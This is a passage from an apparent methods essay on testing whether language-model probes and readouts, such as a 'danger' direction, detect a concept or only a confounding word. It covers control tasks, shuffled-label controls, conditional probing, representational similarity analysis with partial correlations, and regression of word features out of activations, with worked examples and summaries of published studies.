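A difference in means has less room to memorise than a trained probe, because it never adjusts its direction to correct mistakes. Suppose that $V$ equally common word types have vectors of length 1, spread randomly over $D$ dimensions, and that half of the types get each of two random labels. A word's own vector pushes its score in the right direction by 1, while all the other words add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{V/D}$. The accuracy on words seen in training is therefore about

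$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{D/V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 dimensions and 20,000 word types, this is 59%. With 1,000 word types it would be 84%, whereas a trained linear probe could label all of them correctly. So unless the vocabulary is small, the method will score poorly on the control task, and its selectivity will look good.

For a concept that applies to a whole text, such as danger, the auditor could assign the random labels by the text's last word. In the earlier example, "warning" occurs in 80% of the dangerous texts and 10% of the harmless ones, so a direction that detects only "warning" classifies 85% of the texts correctly. If the control accuracy is 59%, the direction's selectivity is 26 points, the same as for Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. A stronger confound would make the result look better. If every dangerous text and no harmless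 text contained the word, accuracy would be 100% and selectivity 41 points.

This happens because the control task tests what the method can do with arbitrary labels. The danger direction encodes the word because the word correlates with the real labels, and replacing those labels removes the correlation from the test.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, provide a real example, though with trained probes. They converted activations from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B into a larger set of mostly inactive features and trained probes to predict parts of speech from those features. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.88 on the real tags and 0.54 when each word type was assigned a random tag. The researchers concluded that lexical identity plays only a minor role, although a probe on the model's input embeddings, which don't vary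 with context, also reached 0.88.

Word identity is therefore enough to produce the whole gap between 0.88 and 0.54. Words with similar embeddings tend to have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn a rule that covers thousands of nouns at once. Random tags have no such pattern, so the probe has to learn them one word at a time. The equal scores don't prove that the layer-30 features contain only word identity, because the two probes may have got different words right, but the control task can't show whether the features contain anything more.

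### Shuffled labels and random directions

Many recent studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among all the examples and retraining the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with probes that sort activations into three classes by the state of the evidence a model has for answering a question. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models with the real labels, and averaged 0.332, about chance, with shuffled labels. The accuracy of a probe that had learned only the words typical of each class would have fallen just as far, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and words.

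*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check that a probe's success depends on the match between labels and activations, and a separate classifier on character sequences to find out how much the text's surface predicts. Other authors draw stronger conclusions from controls like shuffled labels than those controls can support. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) takes strong selectivity against shuffled labels as a sign that models capture information "rather than surface correlations". Barez and colleagues likewise write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but it could equally encode a word associated with the property.

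Replacing the activations instead of the labels has the same limit. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomised activations and took a sharp drop in accuracy as a sign that the probe depends on information in the real activations. This inference is correct, but the information includes word identity.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared its direction with random ones, which had an average AUROC near 0.5 at every layer. Random directions average 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. But the individual scores also stayed close to 0.5, which rules out MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation for the sleeper-agent result, that almost any direction would separate the two sets. However, a direction for the word "benchmark" could also beat random directions.

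### Building the control around the suspected confound

A control can test for a confound if it preserves the link between the confound and the labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed one for their probes of step-by-step reasoning, which predicted whether inserting an activation into another run would produce the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. They built two controls:

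- All activations at the same position get one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting position.
- The real labels are shuffled among the activations at each position. Every position keeps its real success rate, but which activations succeed becomes random.

The table gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
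| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The random labels show that a probe can detect position to some extent, and the shuffled labels show that this would help very little with the real task. Position therefore can't explain the scores of 0.836 and 0.796. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, but the weakest, with an AUROC of 0.524, beat it by only 0.042, which is less than the variation between its test folds. These controls cover only position, so a probe that responded to particular words in the reasoning could still pass them.

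An auditor can do the same with a word. In the danger example, this means shuffling the labels separately among the texts with "warning" and the texts without it. The word still occurs in 80% of the texts labelled dangerous and 10% of those labelled harmless, but nothing else about the texts predicts the label. Without noise, the AUROCs are as follows, with the direction rebuilt after each shuffle:

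| What the activations contain | Real labels | Shuffled freely | Shuffled with "warning" held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| The word and danger | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The word detector appears to succeed against freely shuffled labels, with a lead of 0.35, but its lead is zero when the word is held constant. The direction that also contains danger, $(1, 1.4)$, keeps a lead of 0.13, even though it ranks the coffee machine above the cut brake lines. The auditor still needs the conflict cells to measure how much the word contributes, as with a lead over a word baseline.

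If the word "warning" and danger always coincide, shuffling within each group changes nothing, because all the texts in a group have the same label. The lead is then zero for every method, which is correct because the data can't be used to separate the two.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for artificial tasks in which a model tracks a changing state. It shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes were about 24% accurate, the same as guessing from position, while the real probes were 100% accurate.

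### Splits with no shared content words

Another check puts different words in the training and test sets, so that a probe can't succeed by memorising words. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this with probes trained to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. In most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on unseen words, even though the models' own answers were close to chance. Datta and colleagues left out control tasks because their splits already prevent memorisation.

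Their result also shows that a readout can pass a word-disjoint test while detecting only properties of words. The number of p's in "apple" depends only on its spelling, yet probes for such counts generalise to new words. The best scores, above 90%, came from individual tokens in the early layers, where the activation is still close to the token's embedding.

Concepts such as danger raise the same problem, because a direction can respond to new words that resemble the training words. When the test set uses new words, the baseline should therefore be averaged input embeddings rather than word counts, because embeddings can also pick up this resemblance.

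To make such a split for whole texts, the auditor assigns each content word that predicts the label to either training or testing. For example, "warning" and "poison" might go to training, and "alarm" and "venom" to testing. Words like "the" and "was" can appear in both. The auditor then discards texts that contain words from both sides, which may remove a lot of data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* instead holds out whole types of scenario, which is easier and removes much but not all of the shared vocabulary.

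Control tasks don't work well with word-disjoint splits. When *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* used different word sequences for training and testing, the control probe could not predict labels for the unseen sequences. Selectivity on those tasks was higher than the real probe's score, so it no longer measured anything useful.

A test is harder for a probe when the words suggest the wrong answer than when they are just new. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the operation a model performs at each step of its reasoning, then tested them on passages containing words typical of a different operation. The probes generally still identified the actual operation. This result is better evidence that the probes detect more than wording than their lead over text-only classifiers, which did fairly well on the task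 overall.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what the activations add. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained when a probe was given either an activation from the language model BERT or a static embedding from fastText. For English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, an advantage of 0.16 bits for BERT. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse. In Turkish, it was worse by 0.13 bits.

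BERT's activations also identify the word, so in theory BERT can't do worse than the baseline. But a probe with limited training data may fail to recover the word from them. Subtracting the baseline's score then penalises BERT for making word identity harder to read, even if BERT has added information about context.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the word vector to both probes. One receives the word vector $B$ followed by zeros, and the other receives $B$ followed by the activation $\phi$. The result is the difference in performance:

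$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Suppose that a probe's accuracy is 0.90 with words alone, 0.92 with activations alone, and 0.97 with both. The difference between the first two is only 0.02, but the conditional result, which is the gain from adding activations to words, is 0.07. Out of 1,000 words, the activation probe might correct 70 of the word baseline's 100 errors, such as "love" used as a verb, but miss 50 easy words that the baseline gets right. It would then get 920 right, only 20 more than the baseline. A probe given both the word vector and the activations can get those 50 words right and keep all 70 corrections, for a total of 970.

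Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits of usable information, meaning how much a given kind of probe can reduce uncertainty about the label. This answers the objection that activations contain no more information than the sentence. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original, but a linear probe can't use that information until the document is decrypted. A language model's layers can similarly make information about grammar or meaning usable.

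### What conditioning changed about the layers

ELMo has two layers above its word embeddings. The table shows how many bits of information about each property these layers add to the embeddings under each of the two methods.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
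| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Type of named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's advantage in part of speech came from word identity. Conditioning reduces that advantage from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity accounts for about half of it.

The change was clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers. Under plain subtraction, information about part of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word embedding faded, while the information that depends on context remained much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but left the results for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

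For sentiment, the property most like a safety concept, conditioning gave 0.17 and subtraction gave 0.18. In theory the conditional figure can never be lower than the subtracted one, so the difference is probably a small error from training the probes. An auditor shouldn't expect conditioning to change every result, because it matters only if the activations have lost information that the baseline has. In Barenholtz's place data, static vectors added almost nothing to Llama-2's activations, so the two methods would nearly agree there.

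### Conditioning on words when the readout is a single score

Conditional probing normally uses the whole activation, but an auditor can also use it to test a finished readout by giving a classifier both the readout's score and the word baseline. In the danger example without noise, the score along $(1, 1.4)$ is $c + 2.8x$, where $c$ stands for danger and $x$ for "warning", as before. The word alone classifies 85% of the texts correctly, the score alone 95% with the best threshold, and the two together 100%.

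The readout therefore adds 15 points to what the word alone provides, although the word dominates its score. The combined classifier gets every example right by calculating $s - 2.8x$, where $s$ is the readout's score, to remove the word's effect. A monitor that uses only the score doesn't make this correction.

The weights of the combined classifier are more informative than its accuracy. A clearly negative weight on "warning" means the readout already overweights the word as evidence of danger. With the clean direction $(1, 0)$ and some noise, the weight would be positive, because the word would still help predict the label. The auditor can check the weights of several suspected words at once, as long as each appears in enough dangerous and harmless texts to give a stable estimate.

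## Similarity analysis with word overlap held constant

A combined classifier can correct only for words the auditor thought to include. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares texts in pairs, so it can control for how much wording two texts share overall. Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brain activity with theories of what the brain represents, and researchers now apply it to language models.

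### From activations to similarities

RSA starts with the similarity between the activations of every pair of texts, usually a cosine. These values form a matrix with one row and one column per text. The auditor then builds a second matrix for similarity of meaning, for example from human ratings, and a third for word overlap. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) uses RSA to follow a model's word vectors through training. It explains that such matrices let researchers compare systems with different numbers of features. An activation may contain thousands of numbers and a rating only one, but both give a single similarity for each pair of texts.

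The table shows the idea for three sentences: "He threatened the clerk" (A), "He told the cashier she would get hurt" (B) and "He thanked the clerk" (C). The activation and meaning values are invented. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair.

| Pair | Activations | Meaning | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
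| B and C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

RSA ranks the pairs within each column and correlates the ranks, which gives Spearman's rank correlation. Here the activations correlate at 0.50 with meaning and 0.87 with word overlap, so they follow the wording more closely. Ranking helps because cosines between activations may fall in a narrow range while ratings are spread widely.

A real analysis needs far more than three pairs. A set of 100 texts gives 4,950 pairs, but they aren't independent, because each text appears in 99 of them. An ordinary significance test would therefore greatly overstate the significance of a match. Instead, the auditor can shuffle the texts in one matrix, moving each text's row and column together, and count how often the shuffled matrix matches the other matrix as well as the original did.

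### The partial correlation

Texts with similar meanings tend to share words, so activations that followed only the wording would still correlate with meaning. A partial correlation removes this indirect link. Let $r_{am}$ be the correlation between activations and meaning, $r_{aw}$ the one between activations and word overlap, and $r_{mw}$ the one between meaning and word overlap. Then

$$r_{am \cdot w} = \frac{r_{am} - r_{aw}\,r_{mw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{aw}^2)(1 - r_{mw}^2)}}$$

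Suppose that activations correlate 0.40 with meaning and 0.50 with word overlap, and that meaning and word overlap correlate 0.60. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.50 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.36)}} = \frac{0.10}{0.69} \approx 0.14$$

If word overlap were the only link between activations and meaning, their correlation would be 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, so word overlap can account for most of the actual correlation of 0.40. With meaning held constant, the partial correlation between activations and word overlap is 0.35, so in this example the activations are more closely related to word overlap than to meaning.

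*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) computes partial correlations in an equivalent way. It predicts each of the two variables from the control by linear regression, then correlates the residuals. For the rank version, it first converts the variables to ranks. This method also works with several controls at once.

The partial correlation removes the effect of wording only as well as the control matrix measures wording. Suppose the activations reflect only vocabulary, and a perfect measure of shared vocabulary would correlate 0.8 with the activations and 0.6 with meaning. The activations then correlate 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) with meaning, and controlling for the perfect measure reduces this to zero. But a count of shared words misses related words like "coffin" and "casket". If the count correlates only 0.7 with the perfect measure, the partial correlation is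 still 0.33, even though meaning contributes nothing.

### Word meaning in the brain

A recent brain study shows how neuroscientists use partial correlation to isolate meaning. In *Compositionality in the semantic network*, Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025) reanalysed scans of 85 people who had read two-word phrases such as "ski jacket" in four earlier experiments. For several brain regions, they computed how much the activity differed between each pair of phrases. They then compared these differences with differences in meaning, measured with static embeddings. They represented each phrase by adding its two word vectors, multiplying them number by number, or combining them with a learned transformation.

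Phrases can produce similar activity because they look alike, so the researchers controlled for the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one phrase into the other. They also controlled for how common each word is, how concrete the phrase is, and whether both scans came from the same run. They then computed a partial rank correlation for each person, region and measure of meaning, and tested whether the correlations were above zero across the 85 people.

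The multiplied vectors matched activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a language region at the front of the brain (p = 0.011). They also matched it in the one experiment where participants only had to notice repeated words, which they could do without thinking about meaning (p = 0.014). The added vectors matched activity in the left angular gyrus (p < 0.001). The significance threshold of 0.0125 corrected for testing four regions but not for testing five measures of meaning in each. After a correction for all 20 tests, only the angular gyrus result would remain significant, though a wider search of the brain's language areas also found the frontal result.

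This design measures meaning by the similarity between averaged static embeddings. As with the emotion stories, a match with these embeddings may reflect only associated vocabulary. An audit should instead measure meaning with human ratings or the labels of a crossed set, and use the embedding similarity as one of its controls.

The same analysis can include other controls. *Differential weighting of information during aloud and silent reading* enters separate matrices for the appearance, spelling, sound, meaning and articulation of words into one regression. For a language model, the matrices might cover shared words, averaged input embeddings, text length and prompt format.

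Controlling for another measure can make an apparent match disappear. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) scanned people while they thought about the features of 57 pictured objects. After removing visual similarity from the brain data, they compared four measures of meaning. In the eight healthy participants, a measure based on sensory and emotional experience had an average correlation of 0.13 with brain activity, and 0.12 after they controlled for the other three measures. For GloVe, the static embedding, the correlation fell from 0.05 to −0.03. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that GloVe matched brain activity only because of what it shares with the other measures.

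### Subtracting the input's similarities

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem in comparing two networks. Most networks give similar inputs similar activations, at least in the early layers, so two networks can have similar matrices merely because they processed the same data.

Their remedy is to subtract a multiple of the input's similarity matrix $K^0$ from each network's matrix $K$:

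$$K' = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

The researchers choose the multiple $\hat{\alpha}$ that leaves the smallest remainder, then compare the two remainders in the usual way. In one test, they made two scrambled copies of an image recognition network by adding random noise to its weights. The first layers of the two copies had a similarity of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar images. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

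The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues further trained a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected it to change more for languages less like English. Before the correction, the similarity between the original and retrained models had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the language's similarity to English. After the correction, the rank correlation was 0.92, although this covers only four languages.

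The method assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect on the similarity between activations. Adding squared and higher terms improved the fit slightly in the deeper layers of an image network and hardly at all elsewhere. The correction also helped less in deeper layers, where Cui and colleagues suggest the input's effect may not be entirely additive. There is reason to expect the same in language models, because sharing the word "kill" might bring two violent texts closer together but have little effect on a violent text and one about Python. Subtracting the same multiple of input similarity from every pair would then correct too little for the first pair and too much for the second.

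In an audit, the auditor would compute $K^0$ from the averaged input embeddings, remove its contribution from the activations' matrix, and compare the remainder with the meaning matrix. With the correlations from the worked example, this gives 0.12, compared with 0.14 when word overlap is removed from both matrices, because the meaning matrix still contains word overlap.

The auditor should also add a constant to the regression when the matrices contain distances. Suppose that half of the input distances are 1 and half are 3, and every distance between activations is 2, so the two are unrelated. The formula gives $\hat{\alpha} = 0.8$ and remainders of 1.2 and −0.4, which have a correlation of −1 with the input distances. With a constant, $\hat{\alpha}$ is correctly zero.

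### Equivalent representations with different matrices

Networks that represent the same information equally well can also have different similarity matrices, and the correction doesn't fix this. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four artificial neurons that represent a compass direction. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90° or more away.

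If the neurons are tuned to north, east, south and west, inputs of north and east each activate a single, different neuron, so their similarity is 0. If the tuning of every neuron rotates by 45°, north activates the northwest and northeast neurons at 0.71 each, and east activates the northeast and southeast neurons at 0.71 each. Both inputs now activate the northeast neuron, so their similarity is 0.71² = 0.5. A linear readout can recover the compass direction perfectly in both cases.

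Subtracting the input's similarities doesn't help because turning the compass doesn't change them. The fitted multiple is therefore the same for both sets of neurons, so the correction subtracts the same matrix from both and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The same thing happened in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two copies 25° apart correlated with how the neurons' preferences happened to line up (0.76), but the networks' accuracy did not (0.03).

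The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons cover the same range, unless each neuron also responds to a narrower range. It requires a symmetry in the data, such as rotation, and ordinary text has few exact symmetries. The result is therefore mainly a caution about interpreting differences between models, because a model whose matrix matches meaning less well than another's may still represent meaning just as accurately.

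### Attention heads that follow a concept across formats

A crossed set can separate a concept from format without a partial correlation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used one to look for abstract concepts in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They chose seven relations between words, including opposites ("hot" and "cold"), causes and effects ("rain" and "wet"), and singular and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word for the model to respond to.

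The researchers studied attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention part. They scored every head in two ways:

- For the concept score, they computed the cosine between the head's outputs at the last token for every pair of prompts. They correlated these cosines with a matrix that contains 1 for two prompts with the same relation and 0 otherwise, whatever the format.
- For the causal score, they spoiled the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". They then replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

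The paper sums the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores and calls the result a concept vector. It builds a function vector the same way from the heads with the highest causal scores. The table shows how many heads are in both groups.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
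| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The heads at the top of the two lists are different, but the lists overlap more than expected by chance. Opiełka and colleagues found six heads that appear in both lists of 100, while two random lists of that length would share about two, because Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads.

Question format also affects the two kinds of vector differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but those from the same question type still had an average cosine of 0.55, so they kept some information about format.

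This contrast arises partly because the researchers chose heads whose outputs grouped by relation, so vectors built from those heads were bound to group that way too. The design also controls for format but not for vocabulary. In every format, prompts about plurals are full of nouns and prompts about the past tense are full of verbs, so a head that detected parts of speech could get a fairly high concept score. Controlling for the similarity of averaged input embeddings would test this, but the paper doesn't do so.

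The method can also fail to find a concept. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports vectors for opposites and categories that stayed similar across formats, but no such vector for "previous" and "next". The prompts for those two concepts grouped by whether they used familiar lists, such as weekdays, and by whether they contained words or letters.

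### Steering with the two kinds of vector

To test the vectors on other prompts, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt, such as giving opposites and translating into French. Without intervention, the models tended to translate. The researchers averaged each vector over the 50 prompts for one relation and format, added it to the residual stream at the last token, and measured whether the model switched to the other task.

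For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token each vector for opposites promoted most, and by how many percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
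| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket, because the answers in those prompts looked like "(b)". The function vector from French prompts promoted "su" and "dou", probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for tastes opposite to salty. The concept vectors promoted "sweet" whichever prompts they came from.

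This result comes from one query, and the researchers had tuned the strength of the vectors on prompts about opposites. But across the models, concept vectors from different formats had more similar effects on the next token than function vectors from different formats did. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give Spanish opposites when the surrounding examples were in Spanish, which would be hard to explain if the vectors were detecting English vocabulary.

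When the vectors came from prompts in the same format as the test prompt, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors. Concept vectors also did very little when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but can't introduce one.

They also repeated the causal test across formats, for example by inserting outputs from open questions into multiple-choice prompts. Each time, the test identified between one and four of the five main function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. The paper concludes that the heads that represent a concept most abstractly are largely separate from those that produce the answer.

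A follow-up study, *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), suggests that the concept heads do matter. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues scored heads in 17 models on a different task, continuing patterns such as AAABAAA with B. Removing the heads with the highest concept scores lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number at random, and removing those with the highest causal scores lowered it by up to 42.6 points more. Removing heads tests something different from using them to restore a task, because a head may be necessary for a task even if it can't restore it by itself.

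The follow-up also used RSA to find heads whose similarities matched human brain activity recorded while people solved the same puzzles. How well a head matched the brain had almost no relation to its causal score (average rank correlation 0.017). A head's similarities can therefore match an outside standard even when the model makes little use of the head, so RSA alone gives little evidence that a model uses a representation.

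### Testing one direction

RSA evaluates a whole set of activations, while a readout uses only one direction in activation space. A good RSA score shows that the concept affects how similar the activations are to each other, but the auditor's direction may still mostly reflect the presence of a word rather than the concept's meaning.

In the danger example, the vector for "warning" is twice as long as the one for danger. Suppose the set contains many texts of each of the four kinds, in equal numbers and without noise. The matrices here contain distances, so pairs that differ more have higher values. The danger matrix has 1 for two texts that differ in danger and 0 otherwise. The "warning" matrix has 1 if only one of the two texts contains the word and 0 otherwise.

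| Distances between | Correlation with danger | Correlation with "warning" | Partial correlation with danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activations | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Scores along (1, 1.4) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Scores along (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The whole activations get a perfect partial correlation because danger explains all the variation that "warning" leaves unexplained. This is a property of the activations and does not show which direction the auditor chose, because both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1.4)$ are directions in these activations.

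To test the readout itself, the auditor builds the distances from its scores alone. If $s_i$ is the score of text $i$, the distance between two texts is

$$D_{ij} = |s_i - s_j|$$

The auditor then correlates these distances with the concept and wording matrices as before. The results should include the ordinary correlations as well as the partial one. Here the word dominates the score, since the ordinary correlation is 0.89 with the wording and only 0.22 with the concept, but the partial correlation of 0.49 might look respectable on its own.

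The concept matrix should measure only the concept the readout is meant to detect. For danger, raters could judge how dangerous each situation is, and the distance between two texts would be the difference between their ratings. General similarity of meaning would be the wrong standard, because a good danger readout should give a kitchen fire and a shipwreck similar scores even though the two texts have little else in common.

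Overall word overlap is a poor control for a single conspicuous word. Two texts with 15 distinct words each that share only "warning" have an overlap of 1/29, or about 3%, so a readout that responds to that word may hardly correlate with overlap. Each suspected word therefore needs its own matrix, like the one for "warning", while overlap and averaged embeddings control for the rest of the vocabulary. Another option is to regress word information out of the activations before building any matrix.

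Distances between scores also don't show which score is higher. A readout that scored every harmless text above every dangerous one could have the same matrix as a perfect readout, so the auditor still has to check that the dangerous texts score higher in the conflict cells.

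## Removing word-form information from the activations

An auditor can also remove word information from the activations and check whether the readout still works. If a danger readout still works after the auditor removes everything the activations contain about the word "warning", that word can't explain the readout's success. But word vectors also carry meaning, so the removal can damage the concept too.

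### Regression on word features, one fold at a time

The simplest method is to subtract what the words predict, as Barenholtz did with static vectors. An auditor can replace those vectors with a few features of each text, such as its length and whether it contains "warning". With the features and a column of ones in $X$, the auditor fits the regression matrix $\hat{B}$ on the training texts only, then subtracts its predictions from the activations $A$ of all the texts:

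$$E_{\text{train}} = A_{\text{train}} - X_{\text{train}}\hat{B}, \qquad E_{\text{test}} = A_{\text{test}} - X_{\text{test}}\hat{B}$$

The auditor computes the direction from $E_{\text{train}}$ and the scores from $E_{\text{test}}$. In cross-validation, where each part (fold) of the data serves once as the test set, the auditor repeats the regression for every fold. *Family lexicon*, a study of brain responses to the names of familiar people and places, removed the effect of name length this way.

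Fitting the regression on all the data at once can distort the result, sometimes by making performance look too low. In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) predicted people's sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age. Without this control, the AUROC was 0.84 or 0.87, depending on the type of measurement. Fitting the regression only on the training part of each fold lowered performance, and fitting it on the whole data set lowered performance further, with accuracy close to chance. The fold-wise estimate was closer to the performance on a separate group of 54 people. A likely reason is that the whole-data regression forces the correlation with brain size to zero across everyone, so any positive correlation left in the training part has a negative counterpart in the test part.

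The same study found no trace of brain size in the training residuals, but this check couldn't fail, because least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated with the features on the data used for fitting. Some correlation with brain size remained in new people. An auditor should therefore look for leftover word information in the test texts.

The number of features has to stay well below the number of texts. With 1,000 training texts and 4,096 numbers per averaged embedding, the regression can usually reproduce every training activation exactly, which leaves nothing to analyse. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) limited its features to sequences of at most three speech sounds for a similar reason. Regressing these out of a speech model's activations removed most of the information about individual sounds but left word identity readable, which suggests that regression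 can remove information selectively.

### When the regression takes the concept too

Because "warning" correlates with danger in the original danger data, a regression on the word alone attributes some of danger's effect on the activations to the word. When the concept contributes $(1, 0)$ and the word contributes $(0, 2)$, the regression estimates the word's contribution as $(0.71, 2)$. The method then subtracts this estimate from the activations of every text containing the word.

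Apart from a constant, dangerous texts now score 0.29 with the word "warning" and 1 without it, while harmless texts score −0.71 with it and 0 without it, so the word now counts as evidence against danger. With the noise from the earlier example, a dangerous text containing the word outscores a harmless text without it only 66% of the time. This would have been 92% if the auditor had subtracted the true word vector.

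The auditor can fix this by including the danger label as another feature in the training regression, then subtracting only the part due to the word. The estimate for the word is then $(0, 2)$, the correct value. The new texts don't need labels, because the auditor only has to know which words they contain.

Linear regression can also leave nonlinear traces of the information it is meant to remove. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) regressed sex and recruitment site out of brain scans, but nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still detect them. Balancing the training data by repeating examples from the smaller groups worked better. A neural-network probe might use such traces, although a difference in means can't.

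Regressing out a confound can add information about it to the features. Suppose a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, and the regression subtracts 0.03 whenever a text contains "warning". A decision tree can then detect the word from the second decimal place. *Confound-leakage* tests for this by shuffling the features before the regression, which should leave a classifier nothing to learn. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, predictions improved slightly after sex, age and education were regressed out, and the paper attributes the improvement to such leakage. A nonlinear probe that improves after word information is regressed out is suspect for the same reason.

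### How much similarity comes from word form

A projection deletes a part of activation space that encodes word form in general, so it doesn't need the list of words or features that regression requires. Ait Hou and Hwa tried this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, after measuring how much word form affects the activations. They were studying neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as lenders and riverbanks. Such a neuron may simply respond to the word "bank", though the usual explanation is that models have to pack many concepts into few neurons.

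They chose 407 words with at least two senses from SemCor, a collection of texts with human annotations of word senses. For pairs of sentences, they computed the cosine between the activations inside the MLPs at the target word. The pairs were of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverbank |
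| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Let $s_{wm}$ be the average similarity, where $w$ is 1 for the same word and $m$ is 1 for the same meaning. The lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{s_{10} - s_{01}}{s_{11} - s_{00}}$$

If sharing a word adds $F$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $M$, and the two effects don't interact, the ratio $R_{\text{lex}}$ equals $(F - M)/(F + M)$. Word form's share of the total is then $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. A ratio of zero means that word form and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of −1 means that word form contributes nothing.

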